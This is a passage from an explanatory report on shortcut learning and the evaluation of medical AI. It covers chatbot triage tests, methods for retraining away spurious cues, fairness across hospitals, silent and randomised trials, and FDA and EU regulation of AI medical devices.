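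A lower score after this change could have other causes. Medical questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and with the best option gone, the second best may still be defensible. Models may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in exams. This shortcut would do little harm in a clinic, where nobody offers such an option. Testers could check for it by adding the phrase as a wrong option while keeping the right answer. If the model still answers correctly, it may only be reluctant to choose the phrase when the phrase is correct.

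*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* also starts from MedQA, in an audit of 16 models. It tests each model on the original questions, then continues with only those the model got right. This is reasonable because altering a question that a model already gets wrong reveals little, but it also builds in a small decline. Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses the other 20 from four options. It gets about 85 right, five of them by luck. On equally difficult new versions of those 85 questions, it would get about 81 right, a loss of 4% without any brittleness. Repeating the unaltered questions would measure this loss only if the model guessed afresh each time.

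### The ChatGPT Health triage test

Triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, is closer to what people use chatbots for. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested OpenAI's consumer health product in January 2026, when it apparently ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. The researchers wrote 60 short case descriptions, two for each of 30 medical scenarios. One of each pair included measurements such as blood tests and vital signs, and the other gave only symptoms and history. They presented each description in 16 versions, for 960 responses, and ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

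ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to clear emergencies. All 64 responses were to just two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The researchers also tested four emergencies with more obvious signs.

| Emergency | Too little urgency, with measurements | Too little urgency, symptoms and history only |
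|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection combined | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Sixteen versions of one asthma attack provide much less information than 16 different cases would. The test therefore shows a serious failure on a particular kind of asthma attack, but gives little idea of how often ChatGPT Health misjudges emergencies in general.

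This also does not show that ChatGPT Health used a shortcut. To show that, the researchers would have to find a cue that changes the answer but does not reliably indicate urgency. ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences. This is a real clinical sign, and the model may have given it too much weight. But as with the invented image findings, the explanations may not describe what determined the answer. Doctors can also give a real sign too much weight, so this mistake does not require a spurious correlation in the data.

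The 16 versions tested some suspected cues by varying the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and whether a statement intended to sway the judgement was added. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, none of these had a significant effect on under-triage, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. For race, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.51 to 7.53. In borderline cases, adding the statement raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

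The most suspicious result involved the crisis message that ChatGPT Health can show to people with suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had identified a method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt left out blood tests and vital signs, and in none of the 16 when it included them. These measurements should not make such a patient seem safe. But for another patient with suicidal thoughts, the message appeared more often with the measurements (16 of 16) than without them (7 of 16). The measurements therefore do not always suppress the message, and finding the actual cue would require changing the details one at a time.

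The exam format may have affected the results. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested other models with this format and with free text. In their own asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 letter answers and all 25 free-text answers, and two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

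The pattern reversed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original 60 vignettes. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt. When the vignettes were rewritten as patient messages, it was 50% if the models answered in free text and 21% if they had to choose a letter. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage had recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present, but a one-message test can't measure whether that advice would have worked.

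These comparisons cannot show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to it. They do show that a single percentage from a forced-choice test is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot endangers patients, and that it could be too high or too low. Assessments should let the chatbot ask questions, as it would in use, and have clinicians judge what a patient would probably do after reading its answer.

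A chatbot's stated confidence cannot replace that review. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the available confidence ratings were high, including those for all 23 responses that underestimated an emergency.

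## Retraining a model that relies on a spurious cue

A hospital that finds that a finished product relies on a spurious cue can usually only reject the product or restrict its use, but developers can retrain the model. Retraining methods differ mainly in what developers need to know about the cue and what data they need.

| Method | What developers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue | Crop, mask or delete it from the input | A cue they can isolate without removing signs of disease |
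| Rebalance the data | Collect new cases or reweight the old ones until the cue no longer predicts the label | A record of the cue, and enough cases that go against the correlation |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) | Minimise the error in whichever group has the highest error | The same record, and enough cases in every group |
| Retrain the last layer | Keep the network's features and refit only the final step on balanced data | A small balanced dataset, and features that already encode the disease |
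| Disentangle the features | Train the network to keep the disease and the cue in separate features | A record of the cue |
| Distil from a clean model | Train one model on clean cases and make the main model imitate it | A small set of cases without the cue |

A cue is easy to remove if it is a column in a table, such as the time stamp in the kidney study, but in an image it may be everywhere. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguished two public X-ray collections from two others with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of each image. Developers can also alter the training images at random to make a cue harder to detect. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that this approach made race less detectable and improved fairness.

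### Reweighting the scanner data

Reweighting makes some training cases count more than others. To unlink a cue c from a label y, developers give each case the weight

w(c, y) = P(c) × P(y) / P(c, y),

where P(c, y) is the share of cases with that combination of cue and label. At the invented Hospital A, the weights are as follows.

| Scanner and label | Patients | Weight of each | Total weight |
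|---|---|---|---|
| Portable, sick | 90 | 5/9 | 50 |
| Portable, healthy | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Fixed, sick | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Fixed, healthy | 90 | 5/9 | 50 |

In the reweighted data, a portable scan multiplies the odds of disease by 50/50, or 1, so the type of scanner no longer helps predict disease. The real sign still multiplies the odds by 4. A patient with a portable scan and no sign now has a 20% probability of disease, compared with 69% before. The best classifier for these data uses only the sign and is 80% accurate at both hospitals. It is 30 percentage points more accurate than the original model at Hospital B but 10 points less accurate at Hospital A, so a developer who judged it by the ordinary test at Hospital A would reject it.

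Reweighting keeps all 200 patients, but 20 of them now have half of the total weight. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the weighted data are about as informative as 72 equally weighted patients, while matching kept only 40. If every sick patient had a portable scan and every healthy one a fixed scan, P(c, y) would be zero for two of the combinations. No weights could fix that, so the developers would have to collect new data.

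### Minimising the worst group's error

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a small group with many errors has little influence. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, chooses the model's weights θ to minimise the average loss in the worst group:

min_θ max_g E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y) | group g].

The groups are usually the combinations of cue and label. At Hospital A, the scanner model has an average error of 10% but a worst-group error of 100%, because it misclassifies every patient whose scanner conflicts with the diagnosis. The sign-only model has an error of 20% in every group. No model can have a lower worst-group error, because the lowest possible average error is 20% when all four groups count equally, and the worst group's error can't be below that average.

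Reweighting and group DRO produce the same classifier here, but their results can differ when one group is harder to diagnose than the others. Group DRO gives that group more weight during training. The extra weight helps if the group needs it, but is wasted if the group's errors come from wrong labels.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes less computation and far fewer cases than training a whole network. Suppose a network at Hospital A has one internal feature for the sign of disease and one for the scanner. Developers can keep both features and refit only their last-layer weights on balanced data, which would bring the scanner's weight to about zero. But the method can't make the network use a sign that it never learned to detect.

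### Separating the disease from the confounder

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens compared methods that change the internal features. Their network turns an image into four numbers. It predicts the disease from the first pair, z₁, and the confounder from the other pair, z₂. Training minimises

L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where L_class is the average classification loss for the two predictions, D is a penalty meant to make the pairs independent, and λ sets its strength. For D, they tried distance correlation, an estimate of mutual information, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions of the two pairs. They also tried adversarial training, in which an extra classifier learns to predict the confounder from the features while the rest of the network learns to prevent this.

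The benchmark used three datasets. In the first, the network had to classify handwritten digits as low or high, and the confounder was line thickness. In the second, it had to detect pleural effusion in chest X-rays, and the confounder was sex. In the third, it had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in retinal scans, and the confounder was an artificial image filter. The confounder agreed with the label in 95% of the training images and disagreed with it in 95% of the images in the hardest test.

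| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, effusion | AUC, drusen | Training time for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 minutes |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 minutes |
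| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 minutes |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5 minutes |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1 minute |

Rebalancing, which here meant repeating images with rare combinations of label and confounder, was the simplest method and produced most of the improvement. Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine it with disentanglement. Adding distance correlation clearly helped only for drusen, where the confounder was artificial. For effusion the gain was 0.01, much less than the variation between training runs. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing but took 501 minutes on the digits, compared with one minute for ordinary training.

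MMD may have performed poorly because two pairs of numbers can have the same distribution and still depend on each other completely. If z₁ and z₂ were identical, the discrepancy would be zero even though each pair contained all the information in the other.

After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict a patient's sex, the confounder, from the disease features in 67% of cases, compared with 54% when the researchers added distance correlation. The two models had almost the same AUC, so this is another case of a network encoding a cue without relying on it much.

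The benefit depended on how strongly the confounder and label correlated in training. On the digits, no method helped substantially unless the two agreed in more than 85% of images. For effusion, several methods helped at 70% to 85% agreement. Retraining may therefore achieve little where the correlation is weak.

All of these experiments dealt with one known confounder. Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another cue when developers remove the first, since the COVID-19 networks had several available. Suppose staff at Hospital A also put a ward sticker on 85% of the sick patients' images and 15% of the healthy patients', independently of the scanner within each group. After reweighting by scanner, the sticker multiplies the odds of disease by 5.7 and the real sign by only 4. The best classifier for the reweighted data therefore follows the sticker whenever the two conflict.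 Developers need to repeat the tests for other cues after each retraining.

### Learning from a small clean dataset

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, propose a method for data in which most cases have no record of the cue. Developers first train a "teacher" network on a small set of images that they have checked by hand. They then train a "student" on the large, flawed dataset, with a penalty whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's:

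L_class + Σ_i D_KL(p_i ‖ q_i).

Here p_i and q_i are the student's and the teacher's predictions at layer i, made by small classifiers attached to the layers. D_KL measures how much the predictions differ and is zero when they agree. Imitating the teacher at several layers worked much better than imitating only its final prediction.

The researchers added artificial cues to 2,914 chest X-rays used to detect pneumothorax and to 1,120 images of skin lesions. The cue was faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place. They measured how much sensitivity differed between cases where the cue agreed with the training pattern and cases where it conflicted. The table shows this gap in percentage points for training sets with a cue prevalence of 95%.

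| Images and cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 94 | 99 | 37 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 91 | 98 | 9 |
| X-rays, random square | 79 | 70 | 5 |
| Skin, noise | 96 | 97 | 8 |
| Skin, fixed square | 86 | 80 | 10 |
| Skin, random square | 70 | 48 | 5 |

This comparison favours distillation because the teacher had a fifth of the original images without the cue, while the other methods had only altered ones, and the researchers did not tune group DRO for these data. At a prevalence of 75%, group DRO did about as well as distillation for random squares on skin images. Still, the student also performed well on X-rays from another hospital. When noise predicted pneumothorax perfectly in training, the student's AUC on these X-rays was 0.73, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.74 for a network trained without the noise.

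Just 56 clean skin images reduced the bias substantially. A teacher trained at another hospital also helped but needed more images. The set has to be clean, because the student was noticeably worse when as few as 5% of the teacher's positive cases contained the noise or the fixed square. Boland and colleagues therefore advise removing the most obvious cues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos. They have not yet tested the method on a range of real shortcuts.

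Their results also suggest when last-layer retraining might work. An ordinary network that had learned to use the random square had an AUC of only 0.55 on X-rays where squares were equally common in both classes, but 0.70 on X-rays without squares. It had evidently learned something about pneumothorax that a new last layer could use. With noise as the cue, the AUC was 0.49 in both tests, so the network may have learned little about pneumothorax for a new last layer to use.

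### Fairness at home and elsewhere

A correction that works at one hospital may fail at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections. Models can infer race, sex and age from X-rays, so the researchers examined whether methods such as group DRO and adversarial training could stop models from using these attributes as shortcuts. They measured fairness mainly by how much the share of missed diagnoses differed between groups.

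Ordinary networks had differences of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The corrected models could close these gaps at the hospital that supplied their training data while keeping a similar AUC, although in some tasks the models with smaller gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups.

AUC carried over to the other hospitals better than fairness did. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute. In five of them, models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair at the others, and in three more, fairness at the training hospital was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

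The researchers also compared ways to choose a model using only data from the home hospital. Among models with a satisfactory AUC, choosing the one whose features encoded the least demographic information led to fairer results elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at home. Although encoding is a poor guide to reliance, a model that doesn't encode an attribute can't rely on it anywhere. A small gap at home may come from errors that cancel out only there.

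The size of this advantage is less clear. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ for a comparison across 42 settings. A rank test on 42 pairs of results could not produce a value that small, so it probably comes from treating 1,000 resamples of the data as separate observations. Trafton writes in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that adversarial methods were only slightly fairer on new patients than methods that focus on the worst group. Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own patients and to train their own models when they have enough data.

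Forcing a model to ignore an attribute can also discard information about real medical differences. Suppose a disease affects 8% of men and 2% of women for physiological reasons, and a finding on an X-ray multiplies the odds of disease by 10 in both. A man with the finding then has a 47% chance of disease, and a woman has a 17% chance. In a population with equal numbers of each, a model that can't use sex estimates 34% for both, which is too low for the man and too high for the woman. The model may also have to discard features that differ between the sexes, such as heart size, which it needs to diagnose an enlarged heart. Yang and colleagues suggest matching the model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect, which requires knowing that effect.

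### Do general methods beat ordinary training?

Some methods aim to make models work on data from new sources without targeting a particular cue. DomainBed, a widely used benchmark, compared 14 of them on seven image datasets. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most previously reported gains came from inconsistent testing. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) still found no clear evidence that such methods outperform ordinary training on standard benchmarks.

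Some newer methods score higher in their developers' own tests. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% accuracy for ordinary training and up to 87.3% for newer methods on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Invariant risk minimisation, an older method that looks for features whose link with the label is the same in every source, reached 81.1%. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of about two to four points on three datasets.

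*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many domain generalization benchmarks test the wrong thing. If a spurious cue still predicts the label in the test data, a model scores higher by using it. Ordinary training then looks best, and models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the test data, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Spawrious* (2023) had already pointed out that only one of DomainBed's seven datasets, a set of coloured digits, deliberately includes a spurious correlation.

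In the scanner example, the scanner model would still beat the sign-only model at a new hospital that uses portable scanners for 85% of its sick patients and 15% of its healthy ones. The repair would therefore look like a failure on a benchmark built from that hospital's data.

Qiao and Low offer a different explanation, that spurious correlations may do less harm in practice than in artificial tests. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), a clinical benchmark, found that general methods had significant advantages only when the researchers made the correlation extreme and then reversed it. Even then, these methods did much worse than ordinary training on data without the spurious cue. This result is compatible with both views. A benchmark without such a reversal would miss the methods' benefit, but the result does not show how often reversals occur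 in hospitals.

### How a second hospital can create a shortcut

Adding data from another hospital to weaken one shortcut can create another if the disease is more common at one of the hospitals, as in the pneumonia study. Suppose developers combine data from equal numbers of patients at Hospital A, where half are sick, and Hospital C, where 5% are sick. The real sign is equally reliable at both hospitals, and the scanner type is unknown. A model trained only on Hospital A's data classifies everyone with the sign as sick and everyone else as healthy, which is correct for 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy at each hospital.

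A model trained on data from both hospitals can recognise which hospital a patient comes from. At Hospital C, the odds that a patient with the sign is sick are 5/95 × 4, a probability of 17%, so the model classifies everyone there as healthy. Its overall accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, but it no longer detects any sick patients at Hospital C.

Compton and colleagues found that adding training data from a second hospital can make a chest X-ray model less accurate for some patients. They used X-ray collections from four hospitals and nine labels, trained networks on data from either one hospital or two, and tested both versions on the same two hospitals. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital and compared the lowest of the four values. Adding the second hospital lowered this value in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though it made the training data more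 similar to the test data. The loss was usually larger when the added hospital had a lower rate of the disease.

In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups that the hospital alone would classify correctly and fell in the groups it would misclassify. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. But worst-group accuracy also depends on the threshold for a positive answer. In the invented example, a lower threshold at Hospital C would restore the 80% sensitivity, because the model still ranks patients with the sign above those without it. Adjusting the threshold may also recover part of the loss in the real data.

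Compton and colleagues then balanced the data by removing patients, usually healthy ones, until both hospitals had the same rate of disease. This was better than using the unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 cases, but it was also better than using one hospital alone in only 33 of those. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it removed useful data.

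A cue can also remain informative after balancing. For example, a hazy patch on an X-ray might come from either the disease or one hospital's scanner. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, a patch is stronger evidence of disease at the hospital whose scanner doesn't produce it. A model can therefore still benefit from identifying the hospital. The effect of adding a hospital is hard to predict from disease rates alone, so developers need to train models on data from one hospital, from both, and from both after balancing, and compare their worst-group accuracy.

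## Trials before and after deployment, and what regulators require

A model can pass every check described so far before anyone has seen it in use. Old records can't show whether live data will arrive in the same form, how staff will respond to the output, or whether patients will be better off. Four further steps can help answer these questions.

| Step | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
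|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The model runs on live cases, but clinicians don't see its output | Inputs that are missing, late or in a different form, and changes in the patients | The effect of acting on the output |
| Small supervised introduction | A few clinics use the output while specialists check it | Rejected inputs, delays and misunderstandings | Rare errors, effects on health, and how staff would manage without the specialists |
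| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or clinics get the model | Harm or lack of benefit from using it | The reason for the result, and how later versions or other hospitals would do |
| Monitoring | The hospital tracks inputs, answers and outcomes during use | Later changes in equipment, patients or software | Errors that nobody records |

A model that relies on a shortcut can still perform well in a silent trial, as it would at the hypothetical Hospital A if staff kept using the portable scanner mainly for sick patients.

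### A silent trial of kidney scans

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. The researchers had developed it on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. From August to December 2020, they ran it on new patients without showing the clinical team its predictions.

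| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, random 20% of the original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same live scans after a repair | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, mainly because the original images were JPEG files and the live ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the live images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, most of the lost performance returned. They had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had an obstruction on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

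This was a distribution shift, but probably not a shortcut. A file format can be a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training data, and the training images were all JPEGs. No retrospective test on the original files could have exposed the problem.

Kwong and colleagues tried several repairs on the first set of live scans, so the second silent trial is better evidence that the repair worked. That trial also shows why AUC alone is not enough. The researchers had set the threshold for 90% sensitivity, but on its live scans sensitivity was 99%, and the model flagged almost half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The subgroup results are imprecise. The 100% sensitivity for girls comes from only six scans with an obstruction, and a model with a true sensitivity as low as 54% could detect all six by luck.

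The label in this study was whether surgeons operated. The surgeons did not see the predictions, so the model, unlike a live sepsis alert, could not influence its own label. This also meant that the trial could not show whether the model would achieve its purpose of sparing infants invasive tests.

Other silent trials have found smaller losses or none. *DEPLOYR* reports that the AUCs of 12 models for predicting laboratory results were generally several percentage points lower on live data. One possible cause was that the archive included some data that were not yet available when the live model made its predictions, a form of leakage. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model that predicted whether hospital stays would be short or long was about 78% accurate over six months of live data, consistent with its earlier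 test.

A silent trial also shows how common the outcome currently is. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that deterioration within 96 hours followed 20.3% of X-ray examinations in the retrospective test but 10.1% in a live run. With a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both settings, the share of a model's alerts that were correct would fall from 50% to 31%.

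### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. It had been highly accurate on retrospective data. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the technology site Fudzilla, so a system that nurses could use would be valuable there. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system.

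In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess. Many clinics could not darken the room enough for a good photograph. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

The system was poorly suited to the setting. Its developers had designed it to refuse unclear images, and the study did not show that it used a spurious cue on the images it accepted. A retrospective test that includes only usable images can miss this kind of failure. For example, a system that rejects 21% of images and is correct on 95% of the rest gives a correct answer for only 75% of all images.

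A related study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image for safety. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy, so the problems in the clinics were not evidence that it read usable images badly. But 31.5% of the patients needed a referral, for reasons that included unusable images and poor eyesight as well as disease, and a programme with few specialists has to plan for all of these referrals.

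### The MASAI mammography trial

AI has done well in MASAI, a large randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

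The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result met this standard. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The trial did not establish that, because the confidence interval ranges from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

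The benefits for workload and detection are clearer. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI reduced readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%, although its headline reverses the main result.

The higher sensitivity (p = 0.031) may partly reflect the detection of harmless cancers, which raises measured sensitivity without helping patients. The published rates imply that screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while the number of interval cancers was only about 11 lower. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have appeared later, but others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

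The MASAI trial tested radiologists working with the software, so its results do not apply to software that replaces them. It also did not examine which cues the software uses. If the software relies on a shortcut, the trial shows only that the shortcut did not prevent good results in this screening programme.

### When a good model doesn't help

A model can be good at detecting something without improving what matters to the patient. Software that finds polyps during a colonoscopy had done well in earlier tests, but Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, cite a randomised trial in community practice in which it did not improve the detection of clinically relevant adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It increased irrelevant findings and made the procedure longer.

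Clinicians' responses to a model can also cancel its benefit. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a review of research published in 2025. In several studies, clinicians followed wrong AI recommendations even when they could have noticed the errors, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI. AI support helped in other studies, including one in which a system that checked urgent-care visits in Kenya reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment.

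A randomised trial can detect harm from over-reliance or from self-fulfilling predictions, because the comparison group receives care without the model. Comparing a model's accuracy before and after deployment can't reliably detect these harms.

### Monitoring a model in use

Changes after deployment can make even a good trial result outdated. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a change in the local population and an update to a scanner.

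Errors take time to show up in outcomes. Suppose a hospital sees ten patients with a disease each month, and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. In the first month, the model would find about seven patients instead of nine, a difference that could easily be chance. If the hospital waits two months, until it has seen 20 patients, and investigates if the model found 15 or fewer, it has a 76% chance of noticing the fall. If sensitivity were still 90%, the chance of a false alarm would be 4%. If the problem affects only a fifth of the patients, collecting 20 relevant cases takes ten months.

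Monitoring a model's inputs and answers is faster than measuring its accuracy because it doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. In the kidney study, the share of positive answers rose to 100%, which staff would have noticed within days if they had been counting. A hospital can also track the share of missing values, rejected images and cases from each scanner. These counts can show that something has changed, but staff still need confirmed diagnoses to find out whether accuracy has fallen. If staff act on the predictions, they also need a record of each alert and the response to it.

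### How much testing approved devices have had

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises most AI devices through its 510(k) process. The manufacturer has to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually doesn't require a prospective trial. Three reviews have counted how many devices had stronger evidence.

The first is *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The second is by Windecker and colleagues. The most recent is *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026).

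| Review | Devices | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691, to 2023 | 53 with some prospective data, 6 with a randomised trial |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 41 with a prospective study without randomisation, 12 with a randomised trial |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | 34 linked to a registered trial, 3 tested on patient outcomes |

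The numbers differ because the reviews counted different things. Windecker and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries, which reported a clinical study for 505 devices but did not state the design for 259 of them. The true number of prospective studies could therefore be higher. Only 29% of the 505 devices had results by sex and 23% by age, which makes hidden stratification hard to rule out.

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched the FDA's summaries for trial registration numbers and also searched for publications. They could therefore have missed unpublished studies or trials that began after a device was authorised, and they acknowledge that their count may be too low. The three devices are the ones they could link to public evidence, so the count doesn't show that the other 1,354 have no benefit. Some of those may perform tasks, such as improving image quality, for which a trial with patient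 outcomes would be hard to justify.

### Recalls and missing validation

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices, 60 of which had been recalled, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

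Hardware might confound this link. In data from Windecker and colleagues, 12% of devices that included hardware had been recalled, compared with 2% of software-only devices. A scanner can be recalled for an electrical fault unrelated to its AI. If manufacturers of hardware also report clinical studies less often, hardware could explain part of the link. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year and the medical specialty, but not for hardware.

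Their result is also weak evidence for requiring prospective trials, because they counted retrospective tests as validation. Recalled devices with retrospective validation averaged 1.9 recalls each, about the same as the 2.0 for those with prospective validation.

A later study found a less certain link. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies. The 95% credible interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Recalls are also a poor measure of whether models rely on shortcuts, since a model that fails on a certain kind of patient may never be recalled if no one notices.

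### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The FDA's most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in mid-2026, and its recommendations are not binding. It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, keep test data independent of training data, and report performance in relevant subgroups. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

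The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI sets no new rules. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested for knowledge and safety, and would then have to perform well under realistic conditions. Evidence for the second stage could range from retrospective patient data and silent trials to a randomised study. The weaknesses of exam questions described earlier are a reason not to rely much on the first stage.

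The European Union's AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. The Act also requires information on performance for specific groups where appropriate, and monitoring after sale, but it does not explicitly require a test at an outside hospital. The 2026 Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage.

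Researchers have also agreed on standards for different kinds of study.

| Standard | Applies to | Relevant requirements |
|---|---|---|
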